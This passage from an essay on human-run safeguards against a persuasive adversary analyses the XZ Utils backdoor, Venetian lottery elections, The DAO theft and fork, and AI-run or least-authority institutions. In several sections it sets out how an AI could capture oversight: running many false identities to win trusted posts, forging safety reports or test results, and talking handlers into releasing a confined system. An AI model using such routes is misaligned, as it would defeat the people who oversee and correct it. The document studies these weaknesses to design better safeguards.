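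The adversary also has to recognise the right candidates. Of the 200, about four would comply. Suppose the adversary studies everyone's record and picks 90% of those who would comply, but also wrongly picks 10% of the rest. Its shortlist would have about 23 people, and someone chosen from it would comply only 16% of the time. If it wrongly picks only 1% of the rest, the figure rises to 65%. A more intelligent adversary would presumably judge people better, but even a perfect judge could not get above 98% with these 200 candidates. To do better, it would have to enlarge the pool or add a candidate of its own.

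An adversary that can only get people removed can use the same method, but more slowly. Each dismissal leads to another random appointment, and after ten appointments there is an 18% chance that at least one appointee would have complied. Protecting officials from dismissal helps prevent this, but it also protects any compliant official already in office.

Selection usually involves some persuasion, because someone has to make the appointment. But that person only has to believe that a qualified candidate is a good choice, which is much easier to accept than the claim that a keyholder should break a rule.

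Choosing people who already agree is also an ordinary part of politics, as in the spending over AI regulation in the 2026 US elections. People who wanted different laws openly and lawfully backed sympathetic candidates instead of relying on changing the minds of sitting legislators. No AI system was trying to install anyone. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts total spending at $27.9 million on the first side and $44.4 million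 on the second, which includes some other groups. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races that Gage lists, while Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from a Democratic wave, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. Voters still chose the winners, so the donors had far less power than the adversary in the calculation.

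### How XZ Utils got a second maintainer

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years one unpaid engineer, Lasse Collin, maintained it, and in effect he alone decided which changes went in.

In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), the account's first known contribution, to a program other than XZ Utils, replaced a piece of code with a less secure version, and nobody noticed at the time.

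Tan then offered improvements to XZ Utils. On 22 April 2022, a newcomer called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Tan's latest proposal was still waiting. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* shows that Collin had accepted four of Tan's changes by then. On 19 May, another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained a related version of the program. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that his resources were too limited and that Tan, who had been helping him privately, "might have a bigger role in the future".

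The complaints continued. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Ens expressed sympathy for Collin's mental health problems, then told him that the community wanted more than he was providing.

Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, treats Tan, Kumar and Ens as fictitious identities that worked together to bring about a handover. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. According to *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, neither Kumar nor Ens had appeared on the list before, and Kumar never appeared again after Tan became a regular contributor.

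Tan became co-maintainer, though exactly when is unclear, and could then add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In early 2024, two releases of XZ Utils contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get into computers that used the program.

Whoever ran the accounts only had to convince Collin that a helpful volunteer deserved more responsibility, which was a reasonable conclusion from what he could see. They did not have to turn him into a saboteur. They also supplied their own candidate, so they did not have to search for one compliant candidate in fifty. A lottery would not have helped Collin, since there seems to have been only one serious volunteer to draw from.

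Tan's record of good work was also weaker evidence of loyalty than it looked. Suppose that one volunteer in 1,000 is an infiltrator. Infiltrators keep up useful work for two years 90% of the time, because they have a goal to reach, while ordinary volunteers do so 10% of the time, because most of them get bored or busy. The chance that someone who has worked for two years is an infiltrator is then

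(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.009.

That is still under 1%, so it would be sensible to trust most such people. But on these assumptions, two years of good work has made it nine times as likely that the volunteer is an infiltrator. The work is good evidence of competence, but not of honesty.

The XZ Utils operation lasted more than two years, and a human team can run only a limited number of such operations at once. An AI system could presumably maintain many identities across many projects and do useful work under all of them. This is a reason to expect that controlling who holds a trusted post will take less effort, even if AI turns out to be no better than people at winning a maintainer's trust.

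### Half a second

Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor after only a few weeks. He had noticed that logins on computers running a test version of Debian, a form of Linux, were using too much processing power and producing odd errors. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ Utils, then discovered that the problem came from the official releases.

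Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, warned the public on 29 March. He said that he was not a security researcher and had not analysed everything. He thought Tan was probably directly involved, rather than that someone had broken into Tan's computer, because Tan had discussed supposed fixes for the errors on several mailing lists.

Some of this was luck. Freund wrote that, "luckily", few versions of Linux had yet adopted the affected releases and most of those were test versions. The delay was also a flaw in the attackers' work, and they were already correcting other flaws. In the second release, they tried to remove errors that the first had caused. A more skilful team might have removed the delay too, and most people would not have investigated a half-second delay anyway.

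But Freund's discovery also depended on outside scrutiny, which is hard to defeat by choosing who holds a post. He had no post in the project, so the attackers could not have replaced him with someone more obliging. And because the code was public, he could trace the problem to its source without asking permission. Public code was not enough by itself, since part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases, not in the source code that a reviewer would normally read.

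Outside scrutiny is less effective against a more capable attacker, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 1,000 outsiders use a program closely enough to notice something odd, and that each has a 0.1% chance of investigating until they find the cause. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If a more careful attacker reduces each person's chance to 0.01%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 10%. Outside scrutiny is still a useful addition to a safeguard that relies on a few appointed people. We can't tell from this case how often it works, because backdoors that everyone overlooks are never counted.

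A rule that two maintainers must approve every release would have given Collin a chance to catch the backdoor, but it might not have done much more. He had accepted a co-maintainer because he lacked the time for the work, and checking a clever colleague's code line by line takes a lot of time.

### Ten rounds to elect a doge

The Republic of Venice spent centuries trying to stop one family or faction from capturing its highest office. The doge held that office for life, and the Great Council, an assembly of male aristocrats, had the right to choose him. The council grew from about 480 members in the thirteenth century to more than 2,000 later.

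Molinari (2019) recounts in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* that the procedure developed by trial and error. After a doge was assassinated in 1172, the council appointed eleven electors to choose his successor. In 1178 it began choosing four men who named forty electors, and after 1229 it raised the number of electors to forty-one to prevent ties. In 1268 it added lotteries, and the resulting procedure lasted with only minor changes until the republic fell in 1797.

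| Round | Method | Result | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lottery | 30 members of the Great Council, all aged 30 or over | None |
| 2 | Lottery | 9 of the 30 | None |
| 3 | Vote | 40 members | 7 of the 9, for each member |
| 4 | Lottery | 12 of the 40 | None |
| 5 | Vote | 25 members | 9 of the 12 |
| 6 | Lottery | 9 of the 25 | None |
| 7 | Vote | 45 members | 7 of the 9 |
| 8 | Lottery | 11 of the 45 | None |
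| 9 | Vote | 41 electors | 9 of the 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of the 41 |

No family could have more than one member in any of these groups, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. The republic shut the voters in a wing of the doge's palace, with beds, a kitchen and boarded windows, until they had finished. It treated campaigning as a crime against the state. The first nine rounds took about three days on average. The last round sometimes took a few hours, but in 1618 the voters took a month to elect Nicolò Donà.

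Venice combined lotteries with votes. The lotteries stopped anyone from knowing in advance who the final electors would be, and the votes let the council's opinions count, so popular candidates were more likely to win.

### What a briber could buy

Mowbray and Gollmann's *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007) works out how well the procedure resisted bribery. Suppose a briber controls a share q of the council. The bribed members always approve one another and vote for the briber's candidate at the end, while everyone else supports a single rival.

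Almost everything then depends on the nine men who remain after the second lottery. If seven or more have taken bribes, they have enough votes to fill the next group with their own side, and so control every later round. If two or fewer have, the other side has the seven votes and can do the same. With three to six, neither side has enough votes, and Mowbray and Gollmann assume that the two sides divide the places in proportion to their numbers. The later lotteries then affect the result, and the briber's candidate wins about 20% of the time if three of the nine have taken bribes, 39% with four, 61% with five and 80% with six.

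Let a(i) be the briber's chance of winning when i of the nine have taken bribes, and C(9, i) the number of ways to choose i people from nine. In a large council, the briber's overall chance is the sum, for i from 0 to 9, of

a(i) × C(9, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(9 − i).

For example, suppose a tenth of the council has taken bribes. The chance that exactly three of the nine took bribes is 84 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^6, or 4.5%. The briber wins a fifth of those cases, which contributes 0.9%. Cases with four or more add 0.3%, so the briber's total chance of winning is 1.2%.

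The next table compares this with two simpler methods that Mowbray and Gollmann consider. In one, the whole council votes and the majority wins. In the other, every member puts a name in an urn and the first name drawn wins.

| Share of the council that takes bribes | Majority vote | One name from the urn | Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 0 | 25% | 12% |
| 40% | 0 | 40% | 33% |
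| 51% | 100% | 51% | 52% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 88% |

The majority vote looks safest at the top of the table, but only because everyone else there supports the same rival. If the honest members are almost evenly divided, a handful of bribes could decide a majority vote. In a 2018 working paper version of her study, Molinari finds a similar weakness in direct votes that require more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. In those votes, a few people changing sides can sharply alter a faction's chances, which encourages bribery. The Venetian procedure has no such tipping point, and a briber who wanted a 95% chance of success would have to control about 83% of the council, compared with just over half under a majority vote.

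The lotteries help most by concealing who the electors will be. If a briber knew the 41 electors months ahead, bribing 25 of them would guarantee victory. With the lotteries, bribing 48 members of a council of 480 gives the briber a 1.2% chance of victory.

Blocking an election is easier than winning it. Three bribed men among the nine are enough to deny the other side its seven votes, and in theory they could hold up the election indefinitely. The same 48 bribes give the briber about a 5% chance of getting those three men. Bribing 138 members, or 29% of the council, makes it more likely than not. No election ever stalled in practice, perhaps because the electors disliked being locked in the palace, but an adversary that wanted to prevent a decision might be more willing to wait.

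Most of the complexity was unnecessary for security. Mowbray and Gollmann describe a version with seven rounds and only two group sizes, 9 and 45, that gives almost identical results. They suspect the long ritual was partly "security theatre", public actions that make people feel secure without adding protection. They think it was still useful because it let the aristocrats show one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result.

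### The part nobody could predict

A fair lottery has the same strength as the one-time pad. An adversary might know every council member's debts, friendships and ambitions, but none of that affects which ball comes out of the urn. If all 480 members are eligible, each has a 9/480, or 1.9%, chance of being among the nine, and no amount of intelligence can improve that forecast. The lottery therefore limits only the chance that people the adversary already controlled will be among those drawn, but this limit holds however capable the adversary is.

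That limit holds only if the lottery is fair, and people had to run it. Until 1328 the council appointed one of its own members to draw the lots. After that, the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed at St Mark's on election day, and the first boy he saw afterwards drew the lots. Mowbray and Gollmann observe that anyone who knew the time and place could have trained a boy to favour one side and had him waiting there. They suggest that several members should have chosen the place at the last minute, and that others should have been able to object to the boy.

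A modern lottery can avoid relying on any particular person's honesty by combining several sources of randomness. Suppose three rival officials each secretly write down 0 or 1 and reveal their numbers together, and the result depends on whether the total is odd or even. If at least one of them chose by tossing a fair coin, odd and even are equally likely, whatever the other two wrote. This works for the same reason as the general's coin in Shannon's kind of cipher. The officials must fix their numbers before seeing anyone else's, because the last to choose could otherwise decide the result.

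### The electors and the council

The lottery offered no protection once the electors knew they had been chosen. Boarded windows kept outsiders away, but the electors could still influence one another. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, who was not a favourite, rose from 17 of the 41 votes in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth. People alleged that his supporters had been voting for a candidate nobody wanted, which drew other electors towards Foscari as the alternative, and then all switched to him at once. He served for 34 years, longer than any other doge. If the story is true, a few skilful electors decided the result, and neither the lottery nor the sealed room could prevent it.

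The lottery also could not correct for who was on the council. In 1297 Venice closed the list of families entitled to sit there, which made it much harder for new families to join. Over the next five centuries 532 families held seats at some point, but 70 of the 75 doges elected under the 1268 rules came from families that already had a seat in 1297. More than a third came from the 24 families traditionally regarded as the city's founders. The lottery picked fairly among the members, so it reproduced any bias in the membership. If an adversary raises the share of compliant people in a pool from 2% to 50%, a fair draw of one person will pick a compliant one half the time.

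A complicated mixture of lotteries and votes may be unfair even to the people in the pool. Genoa's constitution of 1528 divided the ruling class into 28 groups and used such a mixture, which was meant to give the groups equal political representation. In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulates the procedure with data on the nobility of the time and finds it was heavily biased.

Venice's long record is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much the lotteries contributed to it. Molinari notes that serious electoral scandals were rare and came mainly in the republic's declining years. No family made the office of doge hereditary, but Venice had largely removed that danger two centuries before the lotteries, when it stopped doges from appointing a co-regent who would succeed them. The office was also less tempting than it looks, because laws strictly limited what the doge could do and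 he had to pay state expenses out of his own pocket. Limiting the powers of a post makes it less worth capturing, however its holder is chosen.

### Drawing keyholders by lot

An organisation could use a lottery to choose keyholders for decisions about AI. Suppose that it trains 100 people and draws three of them on the morning of each decision, all of whom must agree. If an adversary has already won over ten of the 100, the chance that all three are on its side is

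10/100 × 9/99 × 8/98 ≈ 0.0007,

or 0.07%. To have an even chance of controlling all three, it would need about 80 of the 100.

The adversary is easier to catch when it has to reach so many people. Suppose each person it approaches has a 5% chance of reporting it. If the three keyholders are permanent and everyone knows their names, the adversary has an 86% chance of approaching all three without being reported. If it has to approach 80 people, that chance falls to 1.7%. Like these permanent keyholders, the root key's officers are long-serving and publicly named, although their script leaves them much less to decide.

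These figures apply if the adversary approaches people one by one. A forged safety report could mislead all 100 at once, and the lottery would then make no difference. The organisation would also have to isolate the three while they studied the evidence, as Venice isolated its electors.

A lottery also needs a large pool of competent people, which is harder to find for a technical decision than for a vote among aristocrats. A lower standard would admit people who are easier to deceive, while a higher one might leave so few candidates that an adversary could guess who would be chosen. Someone also has to decide who qualifies. An adversary with several years could send in well-qualified applicants of its own, as the people behind Jia Tan did, and wait for the lottery to pick them. Replacing a few members each year and limiting how many can come from one employer or recruiter would slow this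 down, provided that the people enforcing those limits did not owe their posts to the adversary.

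## Rules enforced by code: The DAO and its reversal

A lottery still needs honest people to run it and to decide who may enter. Some designers would rather have no post-holders at all and let software apply the rule. If this worked, it would be an exception to the premise that people carry out every safeguard, because there would be nobody to persuade, deceive or replace. The best-known attempt was an investment fund called The DAO, and people overruled its code less than three months after it launched.

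### A fund with no managers

The DAO consisted of smart contracts, which are programs that hold digital assets and transfer them under conditions fixed in advance. A smart contract might hold a buyer's payment and send it to the seller once a courier's system reports a delivery. It need not be a legal contract, as Hinkes (2021) explains in *The Limits of Code Deference*. Smart contracts run on a blockchain, a record that many computers store in identical copies and extend in batches called blocks. The computers all run the same program on the same inputs, so no single operator can change the result or stop the payment.

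The fund launched on Ethereum on 30 April 2016. Investors sent it ether in exchange for tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. It had no directors or employees, but volunteers checked the identity of anyone who asked for money, and human contractors were to carry out the projects. According to The DAO Wiki, a guide for investors, the fund held about 11.7 million ether in June, worth roughly $162 million. That was about 14% of all ether. The wiki's disclaimer said the tokens were only for use "under the terms of The DAO's smart contract code". Investors had no other document to appeal to if the code did something unexpected.

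Hinkes calls this arrangement code deference, meaning that participants agree to accept whatever the code does. It is attractive as a safeguard because a program cannot be flattered or frightened. But the program carries out a mistake in its code as reliably as the rule its programmers intended.

### From theft to reversal

Warnings about the code began before the end of May. On 9 June a programmer publicly described a flaw common to many smart contracts, and three days later one of the fund's promoters said its money was safe, according to PrivacyTools' *Ethereum Classic*. On 17 June someone used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

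That day, Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that the attacker had called the function for leaving the fund, then called it again from inside the first call, and so collected the same ether many times. It was as if a cash machine let a customer start a new withdrawal before deducting the last one from her balance.

The fund's code sent the money to an offshoot, where the attacker could not withdraw it for about 27 days. Buterin proposed a change to Ethereum's software that would freeze the money there if the network's operators chose to adopt it. A more drastic plan eventually went ahead, which gave the money back. It required a hard fork, a rule change that older software rejects. A hard fork splits the network in two unless everyone switches.

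In *To fork or not to fork*, posted on 15 July for the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. The foundation would use an informal online poll to choose the default setting in Geth, its main software, with each vote weighted by the voter's holding of ether. The poll closed within about a day. Ethereum Classic, the project that later continued the original record, says holders had only 12 hours' notice.

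Holders of 4,542,416 of the 82,054,716 ether in existence voted, a turnout of 5.5%. The reversal won 87% of the votes, so its supporters in the poll held 4.8% of all ether. Opponents would have needed about 3.4 million more ether to draw level, slightly less than the attacker had taken, although the attacker's ether was still locked up. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) presented a working method of buying votes in this polling system. There is no sign that anyone bought votes in 2016, but a poll this small would have been cheap to manipulate that way.

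The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. The new software moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a refund contract, where investors could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. The fork added this transfer, which the old rules would have rejected, and left the theft on the record. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85% of miners, who earned ether by adding new blocks, were working on the changed version. Within hours investors had withdrawn about 43% of the money, according to CoinDesk.

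A minority kept running the old rules, and their version became Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both records. The attacker kept the proceeds on the original record. Ten years later, the attacker's addresses there still hold roughly 3.36 million untouched coins, as Ethereum Classic noted on its anniversary.

### Refund or precedent

According to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, supporters of the reversal argued that Ethereum was young and that a theft on this scale could derail it. Without the reversal, one anonymous person would have owned more than 4% of all ether. The investors had also clearly not meant their money to go to whoever found a sequence of calls that released it.

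In August the minority published a declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016) that called the blockchain "absolute truth" and promised to keep it free from third-party interference. They conceded that a rescue "felt right" at first glance, but argued that it had destroyed immutability (the assurance that nobody will alter the record) and fungibility (the assurance that every coin is as good as any other), which give such a system its value. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper on decentralised ways of making advanced technology safer, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann call the fork a "terrible precedent" because it showed that people could override the code afterwards.

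Before the fork, Todd, a Bitcoin developer, worried in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* about who would exploit the precedent. He asked what Buterin would tell an FBI agent who wanted help with another theft, or a Russian official who wanted to freeze an American exchange's money. Many of Ethereum's main developers also had a financial interest in the outcome.

Although refunding the investors may well have been the better choice, Todd's objection is hard to answer if code is meant to be a safeguard against a persuasive adversary. Once a network has changed its record for a good reason, everyone knows that the record can be changed and has a rough idea of whom to ask.

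### Whom an adversary would have to persuade

Ethereum's code moved the human decision from each transaction to the choice of which software to run. No official could have returned the money alone, however good the argument, because the change required many operators to choose to install new software.

Numbers of this kind give strong protection up to a point. Suppose 50 operators with equal power decide independently, and a majority can change the rules. If an adversary can win over each operator with probability 0.1, its chance of winning a majority is about one in ten trillion. At 0.4 the chance is 6%, and at 0.6 it is 90%. A majority rule therefore makes a moderately good persuader very likely to fail, but a slightly better one very likely to win. Adding more operators makes this change sharper but keeps it centered on a probability of 0.5.

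Real operators are not equal or independent. Todd claimed that in 2016 two or three people could together gather most of Ethereum's mining power. *Blockchain Governance* (2020) reports that major mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power, voted for the fork with 54% of the total. Miners could not carry out a hard fork alone, since users and exchanges also had to accept the new version, but a few people mattered far more than the rest.

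The software's developers also had influence through default settings. Geth's default followed the poll, so a user who opposed the fork had to start the program with a special option. Todd had argued that in a controversy, official releases are "highly persuasive at best, coercive at worst". Suppose that 70% of operators install official releases without changing the settings, and that the other 30% are evenly divided. Then 85% of operators end up on the default side, whichever side that is. The same share of miners happened to adopt the fork. Many of them surely supported it, and all of them had to install something, since anyone who did nothing stayed on the old record. But we can't tell from the 85% how many would have resisted a default they disliked.

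Even so, this process was much harder to manipulate than one official. The argument was public and lasted a month. In its first week, the Ethereum developer Szilágyi (2016) remarked in *DAO Wars* on the "surprising amount of debate" it took to reach agreement. Anyone could read the proposed software, whereas Bybit's signers approved a replacement program without knowing it. Dissenters could also refuse the change and continue under the old rules, which citizens cannot do when a statute is repealed.

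But the operators could be persuaded, and they gave up a founding principle in an emergency, much as ICANN set aside its procedure in the pandemic. Hinkes notes that several cryptocurrency projects also changed their code, froze assets or issued replacements after a theft from an exchange in 2020.

### People at the edges of the code

A smart contract that depends on outside events needs a source of information about them, called an oracle, and acts on whatever the oracle reports. Hinkes cites an oracle failure in March 2020 that cost users of one lending system about $8 million. A contract used as an AI safeguard might release an AI system only after the system passes a safety test. Nobody could bribe the contract, but an adversary could falsify the result or mislead whoever ran the test. The contract would then release the system immediately, whereas a human keyholder might hesitate.

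An adversary can also take control by following the rules. In February 2022 one member of a small fund called Build Finance DAO gathered enough voting tokens to pass, on the second attempt, a proposal giving that member the power to issue new ones. The member sold off the fund's assets, and the other investors lacked the votes to prevent it. The program's rule gave control to whoever held most of the tokens, so the takeover didn't require a flaw in the code. This is a very direct form of selection, since the adversary did not have to convince an appointing committee.

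Hinkes points out that a judge can give orders only to people, not programs, so an injunction may be useless if nobody has the power to stop the code. But participants can still sue one another, and Hinkes doubts that any wording in code or law could prevent this without major legal reform. Later funds therefore provided for human judgement in advance. Although its founders could presumably have made the code final, MetaCartel Ventures, an American company that uses smart contracts, treats "exceptional" results as errors for its members to settle through an internal procedure.

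### AI systems in place of officials

Unlike ordinary code, an AI system might handle cases its developers did not foresee, so it could replace the officials who interpret rules as well as the clerks who apply them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that such systems could carry out an institution's values faithfully for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

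The founders would begin by teaching one or more AI systems what the institution's values mean, including in difficult cases, and storing exact copies in many places. Digital error correction would protect the copies from decay. In the simplest method, a computer compares several copies and keeps whatever most of them contain. If each of five copies has a 1% chance of an error at a given point and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong there about one time in 100,000.

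When an unfamiliar case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original judge, give it the facts and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies differently and have them compare conclusions. The systems doing the daily work would learn from experience, which might make their values drift. The institution would reset them often, test them in simulated crises, and have less experienced copies watch for anything catastrophic.

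This would remove several of the weaknesses in the table for the two-key off switch. Stored judges do not age, so there is no succession to influence. Soldiers and officials can bring down a government by joining a coup or refusing to stop one, but an institution whose guards are all loyal AI systems would not depend on them.

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that the values can be stored, but less confident that AI systems can be made to follow them. They think aligning AI with chosen values is probably achievable given enough time and effort, but admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. The longest lifespans also require an institution with unchallenged military and economic power. They claim such an institution is feasible and warn that it could be a catastrophe if the values were bad.

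Several of the protections would also be weaker against a clever adversary than against chance. Random errors affect different copies in different places, but a misleading argument that convinces one fresh copy will probably convince the others, which makes it another common cause of failure. Giving the copies different backgrounds would help only if the argument depended on the background. The tests also mostly rely on the testers being at least as capable as the system they are testing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution might have to ban any AI better than its own. It would then be secure because it had kept stronger adversaries from existing, so it would not meet the definition of a capability-independent safeguard, which has to withstand them.

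People would also still have to set up the institution. They would train the first judges, write down the values, decide that the tests are good enough and hand over power. An adversary would need to deceive them only once, and the institution would then protect the result against everyone, including the people who had been deceived. A designer worried about a misaligned AI would also need a trustworthy AI to guard against it, which requires telling the two apart, the same problem the keyholder had.

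### Many systems with limited authority

Peterson and colleagues want to avoid any single institution of this kind. They propose deploying many AI systems at once, owned by different parties and serving different ends, so that none can dominate. Each program would have only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least authority. A program that sorts a company's invoices could read them and write a list but could not send money, so an adversary who persuaded or corrupted it would gain very little.

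Their political model is the American constitution, which sets branches of government against one another. They think its framers wanted to avoid tyranny more than to find the best possible government, and that AI safety should likewise aim to prevent the worst outcomes. That aim also removes the need to agree on the right values before anyone builds a powerful system.

The permissions have to hold against a very capable program. Peterson and colleagues make the same kind of claim about this as Shannon. If a mathematical proof shows that an operating system never lets a program exceed its permissions, they write, the protection is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker". Their example is seL4, a small operating-system core that has such a proof and also survived an attack by professional testers.

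This seems right as far as the proof extends, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Trying to prove that no member of The DAO could withdraw more than her share would have exposed the flaw, but only if someone had thought to specify that rule. The proof for seL4 also assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers say. Peterson and colleagues worry that a government could force a chip maker to build in a backdoor, and they consider this the hardest problem after insecure operating systems. They describe a way to make chips that would be difficult to sabotage, but with at least a tenfold loss in performance. They say a security measure that costs even 3% more is unlikely to become widespread.

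They cannot rule out that an AI confined on secure hardware could still talk its handlers into releasing it, but say that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us". They suggest experiments to measure that gullibility, and the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 are only a start.

Limiting authority probably does more to contain a persuasive adversary than smart contracts or AI judges, because it reduces what the adversary gains from each success. It helps less when the dangerous action is part of somebody's job. If an AI system is ever to be released, some person or program must have permission to release it, and limiting authority does not settle when that permission should apply. Having many AI systems also protects less if most of them are copies of a few models, since they may share faults or cooperate easily.

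| Arrangement | What no longer needs a person | What people still do | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Carrying out each transaction | Write the code, report outside facts, choose which software to run | Enough operators acting together |
| Institution run by AI | Interpreting, enforcing and defending the rule | Specify the values, train and test the first systems, hand over power | Whoever the founders allowed to, or nobody |
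| Many systems with limited authority | Blocking actions that a program has no permission to take | Write specifications, grant permissions, make and install the hardware | The owner of each system |

### A rule that nobody can correct

The right-hand column of the table also lists people an adversary could try to persuade. A designer can shorten the list, but a rule that nobody can be persuaded to change also can't be corrected. Ethereum Classic kept its promise never to alter the record, which let the attacker keep the money.

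How much to give up depends on how likely the rule is to be wrong and how likely an adversary is to capture the amendment process. Suppose that people who can amend a rule will find and fix a serious mistake 90% of the time, and that an adversary who captures the process can do as it likes. Suppose also, generously, that a permanent rule really is permanent. The next table gives the chance of a bad outcome for a complicated rule with a 20% chance of containing a serious mistake, and for a simple rule with a 1% chance.

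| | Complicated rule | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 20% | 1% |
| Amendable, with no chance of capture | 2% | 0.1% |
| Amendable, with a 5% chance of capture | 7% | 5% |
| Amendable, with a 50% chance of capture | 51% | 50% |

The complicated rule is better left open to amendment unless the chance of capture is above about 18%, and the simple rule unless it is above about 0.9%. This favours making only short, well-tested rules permanent, such as a physical limit on what a machine can reach, and letting people revise the rest. But the chance of capture rises with the adversary's ability, so a designer who expected a far more persuasive adversary would make more rules permanent and have to accept more mistakes.

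The mistakes could be very large. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution trying to avoid drift could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, or stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. It would then be very hard to either mislead or inform. They would prefer an institution that resists every influence except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. That seems sensible, but it makes voters and their advisers keyholders again.

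Slowing amendments down is a compromise, but it delays good changes as well as bad ones. Programmers had proposed fixes to The DAO's code by 14 June 2016, three days before the theft, but the fund's members had not yet approved them. Another delay, a 27-day wait in the same code, then stopped the attacker from leaving with the money while the network's users argued about whether to take it back.
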